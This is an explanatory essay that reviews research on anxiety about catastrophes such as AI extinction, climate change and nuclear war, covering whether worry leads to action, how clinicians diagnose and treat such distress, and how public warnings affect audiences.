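Whether he has looked into the question matters as much as whether the content writer has. She had read far more than she could use, while he may never have read anything about it. An hour of finding out why the superforecasters and the specialists disagree would probably do little for her, but it could change his estimate a good deal, or leave him as calm as before with a better reason for it.

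## Whether worry leads people to act

Worrying about AI might be worth a parent's lost sleep if it led her to do something useful. Many psychologists and campaigners believe that anxiety leads people to do useful things. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from research on climate change.

In a 2022 review of research on eco-anxiety, Kurth and Pihkala call the useful kind "practical anxiety", the unease a person feels when she faces a new or difficult choice and doesn't know what to do. Someone whose mother needs more medical care but has always refused to enter a care home will probably feel it. The discomfort makes her notice that the decision matters, look into her options and think them through. Kurth and Pihkala distinguish this from social anxiety, which is about what other people will think, and existential anxiety, which is about the size of a threat. A parent's "Should we move?"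 is a practical question, while "What if my daughter never turns twenty?" is closer to an existential one.

Practical anxiety can work only when a person has a real choice to make, more information would help her make it, and at least one of the options is worth taking. Her unease must also be strong enough to hold her attention but not so strong that she avoids the subject. The content writer who spent a month reading forecasts of AI extinction gathered plenty of information, but she was trying to find out how frightened to be, and no forecast could have told her what to do.

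Experiments on other topics support parts of this account. According to Kurth and Pihkala, when a news story made people anxious about a contentious issue, such as immigration, they looked for more information, and with more open minds, than people it made angry. Anxiety motivated people less when they had taken anti-anxiety drugs, or when they wrongly believed that caffeine was making them uneasy. This suggests that the unpleasant feeling itself helps motivate people.

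Kurth and Pihkala have weaker evidence on climate change. They cite a study in which people who doubted that climate change was real worried more, and supported green policies more, than people who flatly denied it. They take this as support for a link between uncertainty, anxiety and action. But deniers think there is nothing to worry about, so almost any theory would predict that they worry less than doubters.

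### Habitual worriers

In *My worries are rational, climate change is not* (2013), Bas Verplanken and Deborah Roy found that people whose worries about the environment kept returning automatically were more likely to have green attitudes and habits. These habitual worriers also tended to be imaginative and open to new ideas. Some climate sceptics have dismissed people who worry about the environment as hysterical, and the study tested whether such people are psychologically unbalanced. Habitual worrying in general is strongly associated with psychological symptoms, but Verplanken and Roy found almost no correlation between habitual worry about the environment and pathological worry.

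The result counts against the sceptics' insult, but it doesn't show that worry made people behave in more environmentally friendly ways. A follow-up by Verplanken, Elizabeth Marks and Alexandru Dobromir, *On the nature of eco-anxiety* (2020), examined worry about global warming in three studies. This worry had no significant link with pathological worry once they allowed for worry about personal problems and the economy. It was associated with a "green" identity, past environmentally friendly behaviour, and feeling determined, anxious and angry. The team concluded that such worry is constructive for many people but part of a wider psychological problem for some.

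Kurth and Pihkala object that the team measured anxiety by combining people's ratings of seven feelings, including guilt and shame. Guilt tends to make people want to repair harm they have done, whereas anxiety is about what to do next. A measure that combines them can't show which one is linked to green behaviour.

### How strong the link is

Clara Kühner of Leipzig University and her colleagues combined 94 studies of climate anxiety, covering 170,000 adults in 27 countries. Dunne (2025), in *What is 'climate anxiety'?*, reports that more anxious people had poorer well-being but were also more likely to save energy, take part in activism and support climate policies. These links held after the team controlled for general anxiety. The team's definition of climate anxiety covers both anxiety and worry, so the results can't show whether the two have different effects.

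Another meta-analysis, covering 20 studies and 34,206 people, found an average correlation of 0.24 between eco-anxiety and green behaviour, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (2024) found an average correlation of about −0.30 across 25 studies, meaning that more anxious people tended to have lower well-being.

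If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and action means that about 58 per cent of the more anxious half of people would also be in the more active half. A correlation of −0.30 between anxiety and well-being means that about 60 per cent of the more anxious half would be in the half with lower well-being. Both links are modest, and anxiety is linked at least as strongly to well-being as to action.

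Anxiety is also linked more consistently to lower well-being than to action. In a survey of 12,246 people in 32 countries, more anxious people had lower well-being in 31 countries, but were more likely to be environmental activists in only 12. The results of the 20 studies of green behaviour varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a correlation with anxiety anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61.

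### Concern and anxiety in the same survey

*Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues, 2026) measured concern and anxiety separately in 2,087 British adults. The concern questions covered how worried people were, how serious a threat they thought climate change was and how urgently they thought the world should deal with it. The anxiety questions covered how often it disrupted their sleep, concentration, work or enjoyment of time with other people. Only 14 per cent had what the team called high anxiety, even though the threshold was just an average answer above "rarely".

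Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to take various actions in the next year. Some were personal, such as living without a car or following a vegan diet, and others were public, such as supporting disruptive protests or joining a community project. Among equally concerned people, those with high anxiety rated their likelihood of public action 1.23 points higher than those with none, and those with mild anxiety rated it 0.63 points higher. For personal actions, the differences were 0.75 and 0.35. More concerned people also expected to do more, whatever their level of anxiety.

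This is the best evidence here that distress motivates people beyond what concern does. But people often fail to do what they say they will, and nobody checked whether these participants went vegan. Some participants may also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make them appear both more anxious and more active and so explain some of the gap. Wolstenholme and colleagues acknowledge the first problem but still write that anxiety increases the likelihood of action, which a single survey cannot show.

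Survey questions can also create a link between anxiety and action almost by definition, when the questions meant to measure anxiety ask about action. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* analysed data on 435 American students and found that "behavioural engagement" was the part of the Climate Anxiety Scale that best predicted green behaviour. Its questions cover things like recycling and saving energy, so, unsurprisingly, people who said they did them also reported greener behaviour. The parts about distress predicted much less.

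### Which came first

Anxiety may lead people to do more, or doing more may make them anxious, as someone who joins a climate group will hear alarming forecasts every week. A third factor, such as caring about the climate, may also explain both. Researchers found an average correlation of almost exactly 0.25 between anxiety and green behaviour. Caring about the climate could account for this if its correlation with each were 0.5, even if neither affected the other.

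The link with poor well-being could have a similar explanation. Orrù, Taccini and Mannarini (2024), in *Worry about the Future in the Climate Change Emergency*, surveyed 343 Italians and found that people who had trouble managing their emotions also had more eco-anxiety. Such people might well be unhappier than others even if the climate were stable.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether worry leads to action. McLean (2024), in *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, surveyed 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand once a month for five months and compared each person with their own usual levels of anxiety and environmental action. People who were more anxious than usual one month did not do more for the environment the next. Nor were people less anxious after a month in which they had done more than usual.

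Few people in McLean's sample had much climate anxiety, so she may have had too little variation to detect an effect. Her method would also miss the effect on someone who became so alarmed in 2019 that they gave up flying permanently, because their anxiety and behaviour would both look like stable traits by the time she surveyed them. A smaller French study by Jean-Baptiste Pavani and colleagues did find that eco-anxiety predicted greener behaviour a month later, mainly among people who had been doing little. But it had only 167 participants and two surveys, and mostly compared anxious people with calmer ones.

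Experiments can show cause and effect, but only for brief fear. In 1991 Donald Hine and Robert Gifford found that people they had made anxious about the environment donated ten times as much money as a comparison group. McLean points out that a fright in a laboratory may not affect people in the same way as chronic anxiety. The experiment therefore doesn't show that months of dread would lead people to donate regularly.

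### Action as a cure

Therapists and campaigners often tell anxious people to act because it will make them feel better. Some activists agree, and one told researchers, "I feel that the climate anxiety lessens by being active". McLean's results don't support this as general advice, but her questions were mostly about individual habits, and acting with other people might have a different effect.

A commonly cited study by Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed students in the United States. Students with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with a group. Individual action, such as recycling, made no difference to the link. Perhaps a group gives people company and a sense that they can achieve something. But depression also leaves people with less energy to go to meetings,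 so the groups may have contained fewer depressed people to begin with. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show that activists became less anxious, and in *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, anxiety correlated much more strongly with collective action (0.46) than with individual action (0.13).

A larger British study, *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025), used data on people born around Bristol in the early 1990s, who said at about age 30 how concerned they were about climate change. One to two years later, the very concerned were no more depressed or anxious than the unconcerned, after the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health and other differences. The study could have missed small effects.

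Individual action did not seem to protect people from depression either. Participants ticked which of 17 green actions, such as flying less or eating less meat, they had taken because of climate change. Among very concerned participants, the predicted depression score was 7.5 out of 30 for those who had taken none and 9.7 for those who had taken 15. The difference is too uncertain to show that green actions worsen depression, but it doesn't suggest that they relieve it. The data didn't cover collective action, so Schwartz's result still needs a proper test.

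Activism can also wear people out. Kurth and Pihkala name burnout as a risk for people whose anxiety gets them involved. Paul Gorski interviewed American racial-justice and animal-rights activists who had burned out, and many blamed conflict with fellow activists as well as the emotional strain of the work. The interviews suggest that the benefits of joining a group depend a good deal on which group it is, though they don't show how common burnout is.

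### What one person can do

People who worry about climate change can change what they eat, how they heat their homes and whether they fly, but each choice has a tiny effect. At current emissions, the world adds about 0.1°C to peak warming every five years, so a person with average emissions who emitted nothing for five years would prevent about one eighty-billionth of a degree. A campaign that gets a city to improve its buses could achieve far more per participant. Both kinds of action help, and neither has to succeed completely to be worthwhile.

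Individuals can do almost nothing on their own to make nuclear war less likely, whereas they can fly less to reduce their contribution to climate change. Storing water and learning to stay indoors after an explosion to avoid fallout would improve their own chances in some wars, but to make war less likely they have to influence governments. About a million people joined a protest against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and five years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters had to do with it, and someone who marched in 1982 could easily have felt afterward that nothing had changed.

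The AI case is similar, though the politics are less settled. If someone gives up a chatbot, the company loses a subscription, but this probably doesn't affect what its researchers build next. A few people have the skills to work on AI safety, and most people can vote, write to legislators or support organisations that press for regulation. A letter may have more influence when few voters prioritise the issue, as was true of AI in Jain's poll, but nobody can say how much it would lower the risk of extinction.

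This makes it risky to apply the climate findings to the other two dangers. Anxiety about what to eat or how to travel can lead to a decision the same day, but someone anxious about a missile launch or a laboratory on another continent has few decisions to make and will soon have made most of them. After that, anxiety can't help her choose, though it might help her persist.

### Concern without distress

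People can also take a danger seriously without being miserable about it. Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, surveyed 339 and then 313 adults in Germany. In both surveys, people who worried more about the environment did more for it and were no worse off emotionally. People who felt hopeless about it had lower well-being and did no more for it than anyone else. In the 1980s, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman found a similar pattern for mental health when they distinguished concern about nuclear war from despair about it. The Spanish survey that compared eco-worry with eco-anxiety also showed this pattern. These findings are correlations too, but the Bristol study, which followed people over time, also suggests that concern does little harm.

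One objection is that painless concern doesn't last. Verplanken's team thought worry could influence behaviour because it kept coming back out of habit. An activist whom Kurth and Pihkala quote avoids meat and flying "just because it feels too bad", and might well go back to both if it stopped feeling bad. Concern without distress can also easily lead to no action. In Jain's poll, most of the voters who said AI was likely to cause extinction didn't treat it as a priority.

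Other emotions besides distress can also sustain a commitment. Anger may do so with less harm to the person. *Emotions and distress in response to the climate crisis*, a thesis from the University of Southampton, found that angrier people behaved in greener ways, apparently because they concentrated on solving problems. Hope may help as well, although the evidence on young people is mixed. Rodney-Wolf and colleagues found three studies that linked climate hope or a belief in one's own influence to more anxiety, and two that linked pessimism or feeling powerless to more anxiety.

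Some commitments need no feeling once a person has made them. A worried parent could spend one evening choosing an organisation to support, set up a monthly payment and put a date in her calendar for writing to her representative. The payments would continue whether or not she still felt worried. She would still need some reason to reconsider them when the evidence changed, and perhaps a little recurring worry would help with that. How much worry people need to keep acting for years is unknown, since McLean's study, the most careful test of anxiety and action in this area, lasted only five months.

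## When worry becomes a disorder, and what treats it

Catastrophic-risk anxiety is not a diagnosis, so a doctor will usually assess a patient who complains of it against the criteria for a disorder that already has a name. The closest is generalised anxiety disorder. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, reproduces the criteria from the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Together with a requirement about distress and impairment, they come to this:

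1. The person has worried excessively about a number of things, on more days than not, for at least six months.
2. They find the worry hard to control.
3. They have at least three of six symptoms (one is enough in a child): restlessness, tiring easily, trouble concentrating, irritability, tense muscles and disturbed sleep.
4. The worry causes significant distress or gets in the way of daily life.

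The clinician also has to rule out other explanations, such as an overactive thyroid, a drug or another mental disorder.

### Applying the criteria to a real danger

"Excessive" is the hardest word in the list to apply. AllPsych's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* explains it as out of proportion to the situation, so a clinician needs some idea of how serious the situation is. She usually has one when a patient worries about an exam or a mole. If he worries about extinction, she would have to choose between experts who put the chance at 10 per cent a decade and forecasters who put it at 0.05 per cent. Jo's (2026) review for psychiatrists, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, says clinicians must judge whether a fear rests on realistic risks or has become persistently disproportionate to the threat. It doesn't explain how to do that when experts disagree about the size of the threat.

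Clinicians can often judge whether worry is excessive from how the patient spends his time, which they are competent to assess, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe themselves. Going over the same question for four hours a day is excessive whichever estimate of the probability is right, because the fourth hour adds nothing to the first.

Because the definition requires worry about "a number of things", someone who worries constantly about AI and nothing else doesn't strictly meet it, however ill she is. She might receive a different diagnosis, such as an adjustment disorder. In practice, a fear of extinction usually spreads to other concerns. If she also lies awake over whether to save for a pension, whether her daughter should bother with exams and what her headaches mean, she meets this part of the definition.

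The six-month rule is meant to exclude temporary reactions. People whose worry began with the AI insiders' warnings of September 2026 can't meet it before March 2027, though they don't need to wait until then to ask for help. But the rule is less informative about a danger that lasts for decades, since a person might reasonably still be uneasy after six months if nothing has been resolved.

The criteria of whether worry is hard to control and whether it comes with tense muscles and broken sleep don't depend on how real the danger is. A clinician can ask a cancer patient the same questions. These criteria are probably the most useful ones for catastrophic worry, because the clinician and the patient can agree on the answers without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

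Impairment can be hard to judge. A student might drop out of university because he thinks AI will make his degree worthless or kill him before he can use it. He may have stopped functioning, or he may have made a decision that his tutors dislike. It would help to know whether he left to do something else, and whether he stands by the choice when he is calm.

### Right and ill, wrong and well

A woman who has read the forecasts carefully puts the chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years at 5 per cent, which is a defensible figure. For eight months she has woken at 3 a.m. most nights. She checks the news dozens of times a day, snaps at her children, can't finish a report and has had a warning at work. Her worry is an illness because of what it does to her sleep, family life and work, whether or not her estimate is right.

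A person can be wrong about a risk without having a disorder. For example, a retired man might believe that the nuclear power station along the coast could explode like an atomic bomb, which is impossible because its fuel is not enriched enough. He might sign a petition, keep iodine tablets in a drawer and think about the station when he drives past it, but still sleep well.

The man is healthy, and correcting his physics would remove his worry. Correcting the woman's estimate, if it is wrong, might not help her much, because people who worry as she does often start worrying about something else.

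### Checking, and certainty

Some people who seem to have generalised anxiety have something closer to obsessive-compulsive disorder. They have a frightening thought, do something to relieve it, feel better for a few minutes, and then have the thought again. When the fear is about AI, the compulsion is often to search for reassurance. Jo describes patients who repeatedly look up AI news to calm themselves, but become more anxious as they find more alarming material. The content writer who spent a month looking for an article saying that most experts were unworried shows how long such a search can last, though that doesn't mean she had the disorder.

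An uncertain danger easily sustains this cycle because neither an article nor a friend's repeated reassurance can settle the question. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder therefore help patients resist the urge to check and discover that the distress subsides anyway. Jo also advises clinicians to find out whether a patient is using a chatbot for reassurance. A chatbot is worse than a friend in this respect because it will answer the same question any number of times.

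Depression can also look like a belief about AI. An anxious person typically asks "What if?", whereas a depressed one may be sure that everyone will die and that nothing is worth starting. Such certainty can be a sign of depression because the evidence doesn't support it, but a few people reach very high estimates by argument and are in good spirits. Hopelessness is a stronger sign if it extends to things unrelated to AI, such as the person's marriage or her worth as a friend, or if it began before she read about AI. Depression is treatable, and a patient who thinks treatment is pointless because the world is ending may be describing a symptom. Anybody who is thinking about suicide needs help immediately, whatever they believe about AI.

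Jo also mentions the possibility that a patient has lost touch with reality. Many researchers fear that a future AI system will escape control, but someone who is sure that a chatbot is already controlling their thoughts needs urgent psychiatric attention.

### Does worry make people ill?

Most studies that link worry about catastrophes to poor mental health ask about both on the same day. For example, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression. But depressed people may find the news more frightening. To find out which came first, researchers have to survey the same people again later.

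McBride, Hammond and colleagues (2021) followed 13,453 adults in New Zealand who answered the same national survey in two successive years. People who were more concerned about climate change were slightly more distressed a year later than their earlier distress would have predicted. Their life satisfaction was no different. Age made no difference either, though the researchers had expected young adults to suffer more.

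The analysis takes earlier distress into account, so the result can't be explained just by unhappy people worrying more about the climate. Something the survey didn't measure, such as a pessimistic temperament, could still cause concern first and distress later. A sample this large can also detect effects too small for anyone to notice in their own life. PsyPost's *longitudinal study finds no association between climate concern and life satisfaction* reports that over 83 per cent of the participants were New Zealanders of European descent, so the result may not apply to people facing greater danger from the climate.

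A study of 5,155 adults in 11 European countries found a larger effect, but its design was weaker. Researchers asked people how worried they were about climate change, and later in 2022 asked about their symptoms. The odds of scoring in the range for clinical anxiety were 38 per cent higher among people who had been very or extremely worried. For example, if 15 per cent of less worried people scored that high, about 20 per cent of the more worried group would. Worry had no clear link with depression or restless sleep.

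However, the study did not measure participants' anxiety at the start. Someone who had been anxious since school would probably have told the first interviewer that she was very worried about the climate, and would also have scored high on the later questionnaire, even if climate worry had not added to her anxiety. Major-Smith and colleagues note that the study found little sign of a link in the UK. That agrees with their own results from Bristol, which took earlier mental health into account and showed almost no link.

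The evidence on nuclear war is older and more striking. In the six weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, about 1,500 Finnish secondary-school pupils reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, analysed 626 of them who also filled in a mental-health questionnaire in 1995. Of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42 per cent scored above the threshold for a probable disorder in 1995, compared with 24 per cent of those who had never feared it. After the team adjusted for temperament and coping style, the odds were still about twice as high for the weekly worriers as for those who had never feared it.

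The threshold was low, at only five troubled answers out of 36. More than a third of the young women passed it, so many of these "disorders" were probably ordinary distress. The team left out people who had already used mental-health services, but did not give the questionnaire in 1990 and so couldn't see who was struggling before the study began. A generally anxious temperament predicted who passed the threshold better than fear of war did. In the most anxious group, 51 per cent passed, compared with 13 per cent of the least anxious. Despite their paper's title, Poikolainen and colleagues conclude that frequent fear of nuclear war may either contribute to illness or merely reveal that a teenager is vulnerable to it.

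The New Zealand and Bristol studies deserve the most weight because they accounted for how people felt beforehand. One found a small effect and the other found none, so ordinary concern about a catastrophe probably does the average adult little harm. It could still do a few people great harm, and they are the ones likely to turn up in a clinic.

### Treating a fear that may be true

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the best-tested talking treatment for anxiety, often works by checking a fear against the facts. A patient who thinks "AI will take my job" looks for evidence and reaches a more balanced view, perhaps that AI will take over some tasks and leave others. Jo recommends this for anxiety about AI, and also suggests that patients gradually start using AI tools, beginning with an easy task such as summarising a document, so that they can compare the actual risk with what they expected.

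This advice is sensible for someone afraid of her office software, but it does not work for a fear of extinction. The parent already knows that it is safe to have a chatbot summarise a document. She worries about systems that don't exist yet. A therapist who tries to persuade her that AI is just another change she can adapt to is taking a side in a dispute among experts, and he may lose her trust if she knows the literature better than he does.

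Other methods change how she responds to the fear without disputing whether it is true. The simplest is to limit the time she spends worrying. When a worry comes, she notes it and puts it off until a fixed half-hour later in the day, which she spends thinking about it and writing down which parts she can do something about. In 1983 Thomas Borkovec and colleagues found that students who worried a lot spent less of the day worrying when they followed instructions like these. She loses nothing by waiting, since the chance of extinction will be the same a few hours later.

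Another treatment has patients practise tolerating uncertainty. Michel Dugas, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues in Quebec think chronic worriers suffer mainly because they find uncertainty intolerable. Their patients deliberately leave small things uncertain, for instance by sending an email without rereading it, then move on to bigger ones. In a trial published in 2000, about three-quarters of 26 patients no longer had generalised anxiety disorder afterwards. The parent might start by going a day without looking at AI news. She will never find out whether the right figure is 0.7 or 5 per cent, but she has lived for years without knowing her real chance of getting cancer.

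Acceptance and commitment therapy doesn't try to remove the anxiety. Patients learn to recognize their worries as thoughts. "My daughter won't turn twenty" becomes "I am having the thought that my daughter won't turn twenty", which is true whether or not the prediction is. This makes it easier to notice the thought without acting on it. The technique would work equally well on a warning that somebody ought to act on, so it suits people who have already considered the evidence better than people who are avoiding it.

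In the same therapy, patients work out what they care about and act on it, whether or not they are anxious. Jo asks what meaningful thing a person can do today even while afraid. The parent might write to her representative or take her daughter swimming. It is unclear whether activism itself relieves distress, but acting on one's values can be worthwhile even if it doesn't.

Rationing news is the most ordinary of these methods and probably the easiest to start. Jo suggests choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them, and not searching before bed or when very anxious. Very little that affects the risk of extinction changes within a few hours. Someone living through a nuclear crisis might have a better reason to check, but could ask a calmer friend to call if anything happens.

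Doctors also prescribe antidepressants such as sertraline for generalised anxiety disorder, and these can help whether or not the danger is real.

### The Swedish trial

The best test of treatment for this kind of distress comes from Linköping University in Sweden, where a team built an eight-week online CBT course called ClimateCope. Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 people aged 23 to 73, mainly through social media, and randomly assigned half to the course and half to a waiting list. Everyone on the course took an introductory and a closing module, plus others chosen to suit their symptoms and wishes. Psychology students in the last stage of training sent weekly feedback by text message. The material deliberately did not question the reality or seriousness of the climate crisis.

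After eight weeks the treated group was doing much better on four measures.

| Measure | Difference from the waiting list, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.87 |
| Climate-related distress | 0.79 |
| Quality of life | 0.79 |
| Stress | 0.76 |

A difference of 0.79 means that the average treated person ended up less distressed than about 79 per cent of the people still waiting. The treatment was for what most people would call climate anxiety, and it relieved depression and stress, but it made no significant difference to anxiety, insomnia or alcohol use. The trial may have been too small to detect these effects, since with 30 people in each group it would have missed a medium-sized effect about half the time.

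The waiting list is a bigger problem. People on it know they are getting no treatment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the exercises from the effects of eight weeks of attention and of expecting to improve. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a similar trial from the summer of 2020, which compared seven weeks of tailored online CBT with a waiting list in 52 people and also found moderate to large effects. This kind of therapy may work about equally well whenever the danger is real, or small trials with waiting lists may tend to produce effects of this size.

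Even an untreated comparison group is much better than none. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, a pilot with primary-school children, eco-anxiety fell over time whether or not the children attended the arts and philosophy sessions. Without the comparison group, the sessions would have seemed to work. There was no sign that talking about the climate in the sessions made children more anxious, which parents and teachers sometimes fear.

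For *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (2024), Lindhe, Berg and colleagues telephoned nine people who had taken the Swedish course. Many said their feelings about the climate had not fundamentally changed. They still thought it sensible to worry, but had stopped believing that their suffering did any good. One compared the change to putting on her own oxygen mask before helping other passengers. Another said her "doomsday panic" had given way to a "sober concern" that no longer limited her life, although she still thought about the climate often.

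Their behaviour changed in different ways. One woman replaced her heating system, and another joined the activists she had been too stuck to approach. A third sold one of her companies and turned down volunteer work, so for a while she did less for the climate. For some, the war in Ukraine broke out during the treatment and pushed climate change into the background. The course had not been designed to address a second catastrophe.

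These interviews show that a person can become much less miserable while still worrying, but not how often this happens. Only nine of the original 60 agreed to talk, and all nine had improved. The interviewer had also helped write the course and worked on it as a therapist, so anyone who thought it useless had little reason to say so.

No published trial seems to have tested a treatment for fear of an AI catastrophe or of nuclear war. Jo says that studies of treatment for any kind of AI anxiety are scarce. Even for climate distress, more trials are planned than finished. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, 2025), for example, is the plan for a feasibility trial. A therapist treating someone who is terrified of AI has to adapt methods from the climate work and from the treatment of generalised anxiety. The methods for handling time,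 uncertainty and news should transfer easily. Acting on one's values may be harder to adapt, because the Swedish patients could change their heating and there is no obvious equivalent for AI.

### Treating people for a political problem

Niedzwiedz and colleagues report that some scholars think the focus on eco-anxiety treats environmental damage as a medical issue, puts too much emphasis on individuals and takes the politics out of it. This objection is stronger for AI, because it seems perverse to teach the public to accept uncomfortable thoughts if companies are building something that their own staff warn may kill everyone. One of the Swedish patients made a similar but milder complaint, that the course kept "a pretty big focus on the individual".

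Some of these critics prefer the term "environmental moral distress", meaning anguish at a wrong, such as a government going back on its climate policy. The term implies that the cause lies outside the sufferer, and it may describe an angry citizen better than any anxiety scale does, but it doesn't help to treat someone who has slept badly for months.

Treating people whom a danger has made ill is compatible with trying to reduce the danger. Doctors in a smoky city are not expected to withhold inhalers to keep up the pressure for clean air. Someone too exhausted to finish a report is also unlikely to help a campaign much. The Swedish patients did not do significantly less for the environment than people on the waiting list, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest drop.

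The comparison with an inhaler fails in one respect, because therapy can change what the patient believes about the danger. If a therapist tries to convince her that the danger is smaller than she believes, without better evidence than she has, the critics are right that he is doing politics and calling it therapy. The Swedish course avoided this by making clear to patients from the start that it would not dispute the danger.

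## What public warnings about AI do to the people who hear them

Public warnings about AI had frightened some of the clients therapists saw in 2026. The people who gave those warnings chose what to say and how to say it. The effects of such warnings are easiest to study in an older case.

### "The Day After"

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Psychiatrists' and paediatricians' associations had warned that it could harm viewers' mental health. The federal emergency agency had taken on extra staff, and doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons had kept the next day free. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. Many news stories about the broadcast still opened with distraught viewers, even when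 they described just as many calm ones.

Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, gave 37 viewers of a film about nuclear war a standard anxiety questionnaire immediately before and after they watched it. The average score, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from 40.9 to 54.7. Three days later, the scores of the 19 people who answered again had returned to their starting level. The other 18 didn't return the last questionnaire, and they may have been the most upset. The study also had no comparison group, and in an earlier study a film of accidents in a woodworking shop had raised students' scores by about as much. The increase may therefore have been an ordinary response to gruesome pictures and had little to do with nuclear war.

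Larger studies disagree about whether the film changed anything else. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. Opinions about weapons and nuclear war were much the same in both groups, and no new protest movement followed. President Reagan gained support, although many people had expected the film to discredit his arms policy.

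In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards, and found substantial changes. People felt more passive about nuclear war and less able to do anything to prevent it. They thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to survive. But more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

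Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, and Schofield and Pavelchak attributed them to the publicity. Other news could have had the same effect, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because one asked mainly about policy and the other about feelings and intentions. A film can make people gloomier about a danger without changing their minds about what the government should do. An older documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, seems to have affected both feelings and policy views. *Sensitizing People by Making the Abstract Concrete* (Granberg and Faye, 1972) found that viewers became more anxious about nuclear war, wanted a stronger provocation before going to war, and would accept fewer casualties.

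Campaigners often remember *The Day After* as a triumph. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that mobilised the public, but the telephone surveys suggest its effect was modest. This may be partly because viewers already knew about the danger. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Many people who read about AI and extinction in September 2026 had never heard that insiders took the idea seriously, so they may have been more shocked.

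### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Axios reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views and that Hubinger's support had made it far more explosive. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that must have read it.

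In 1983 viewers knew about the film weeks in advance. ABC followed it with a live discussion in which Henry Kissinger, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others debated deterrence, and audience members asked calm, well-informed questions. Coxon's readers mostly came across his warning on a phone, between other posts, with strangers' reactions underneath.

The coverage that followed gave people very different ideas of what they could do. Coxon told a television interviewer that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from science-fiction films such as *The Terminator*, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). The network also headlined a clip with his claim that prepping would not help in an AI takeover. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026)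 argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight instead of panic. Both messages present AI as dangerous, but only the experts' message includes something people could ask a government to do.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

The largest experiments are by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, some covered present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some covered benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the extinction headlines made people more concerned about extinction but not less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more than extinction did.

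This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination and lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others, while a reader can worry about two things at once.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared different tones of warning in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Each read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or none. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

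The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9 per cent gave the risk of extinction the top score on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2 per cent of those who read nothing. It also raised support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The forum's automatic summary therefore overstates the result when it attributes greater support for regulation to hope.

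People who felt more fear while reading were more in favour of regulation, as were people who thought regulation would work. The belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear. Readers found the frightening article less credible. The study used only one article for each tone, so these differences could come from some other feature of the writing, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

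Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaigning organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They argued in November 2025 that people notice warnings about extinction and then dismiss them. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience ten months later, which shows that such a warning can attract attention, but it is too early to say whether people then dismissed it.

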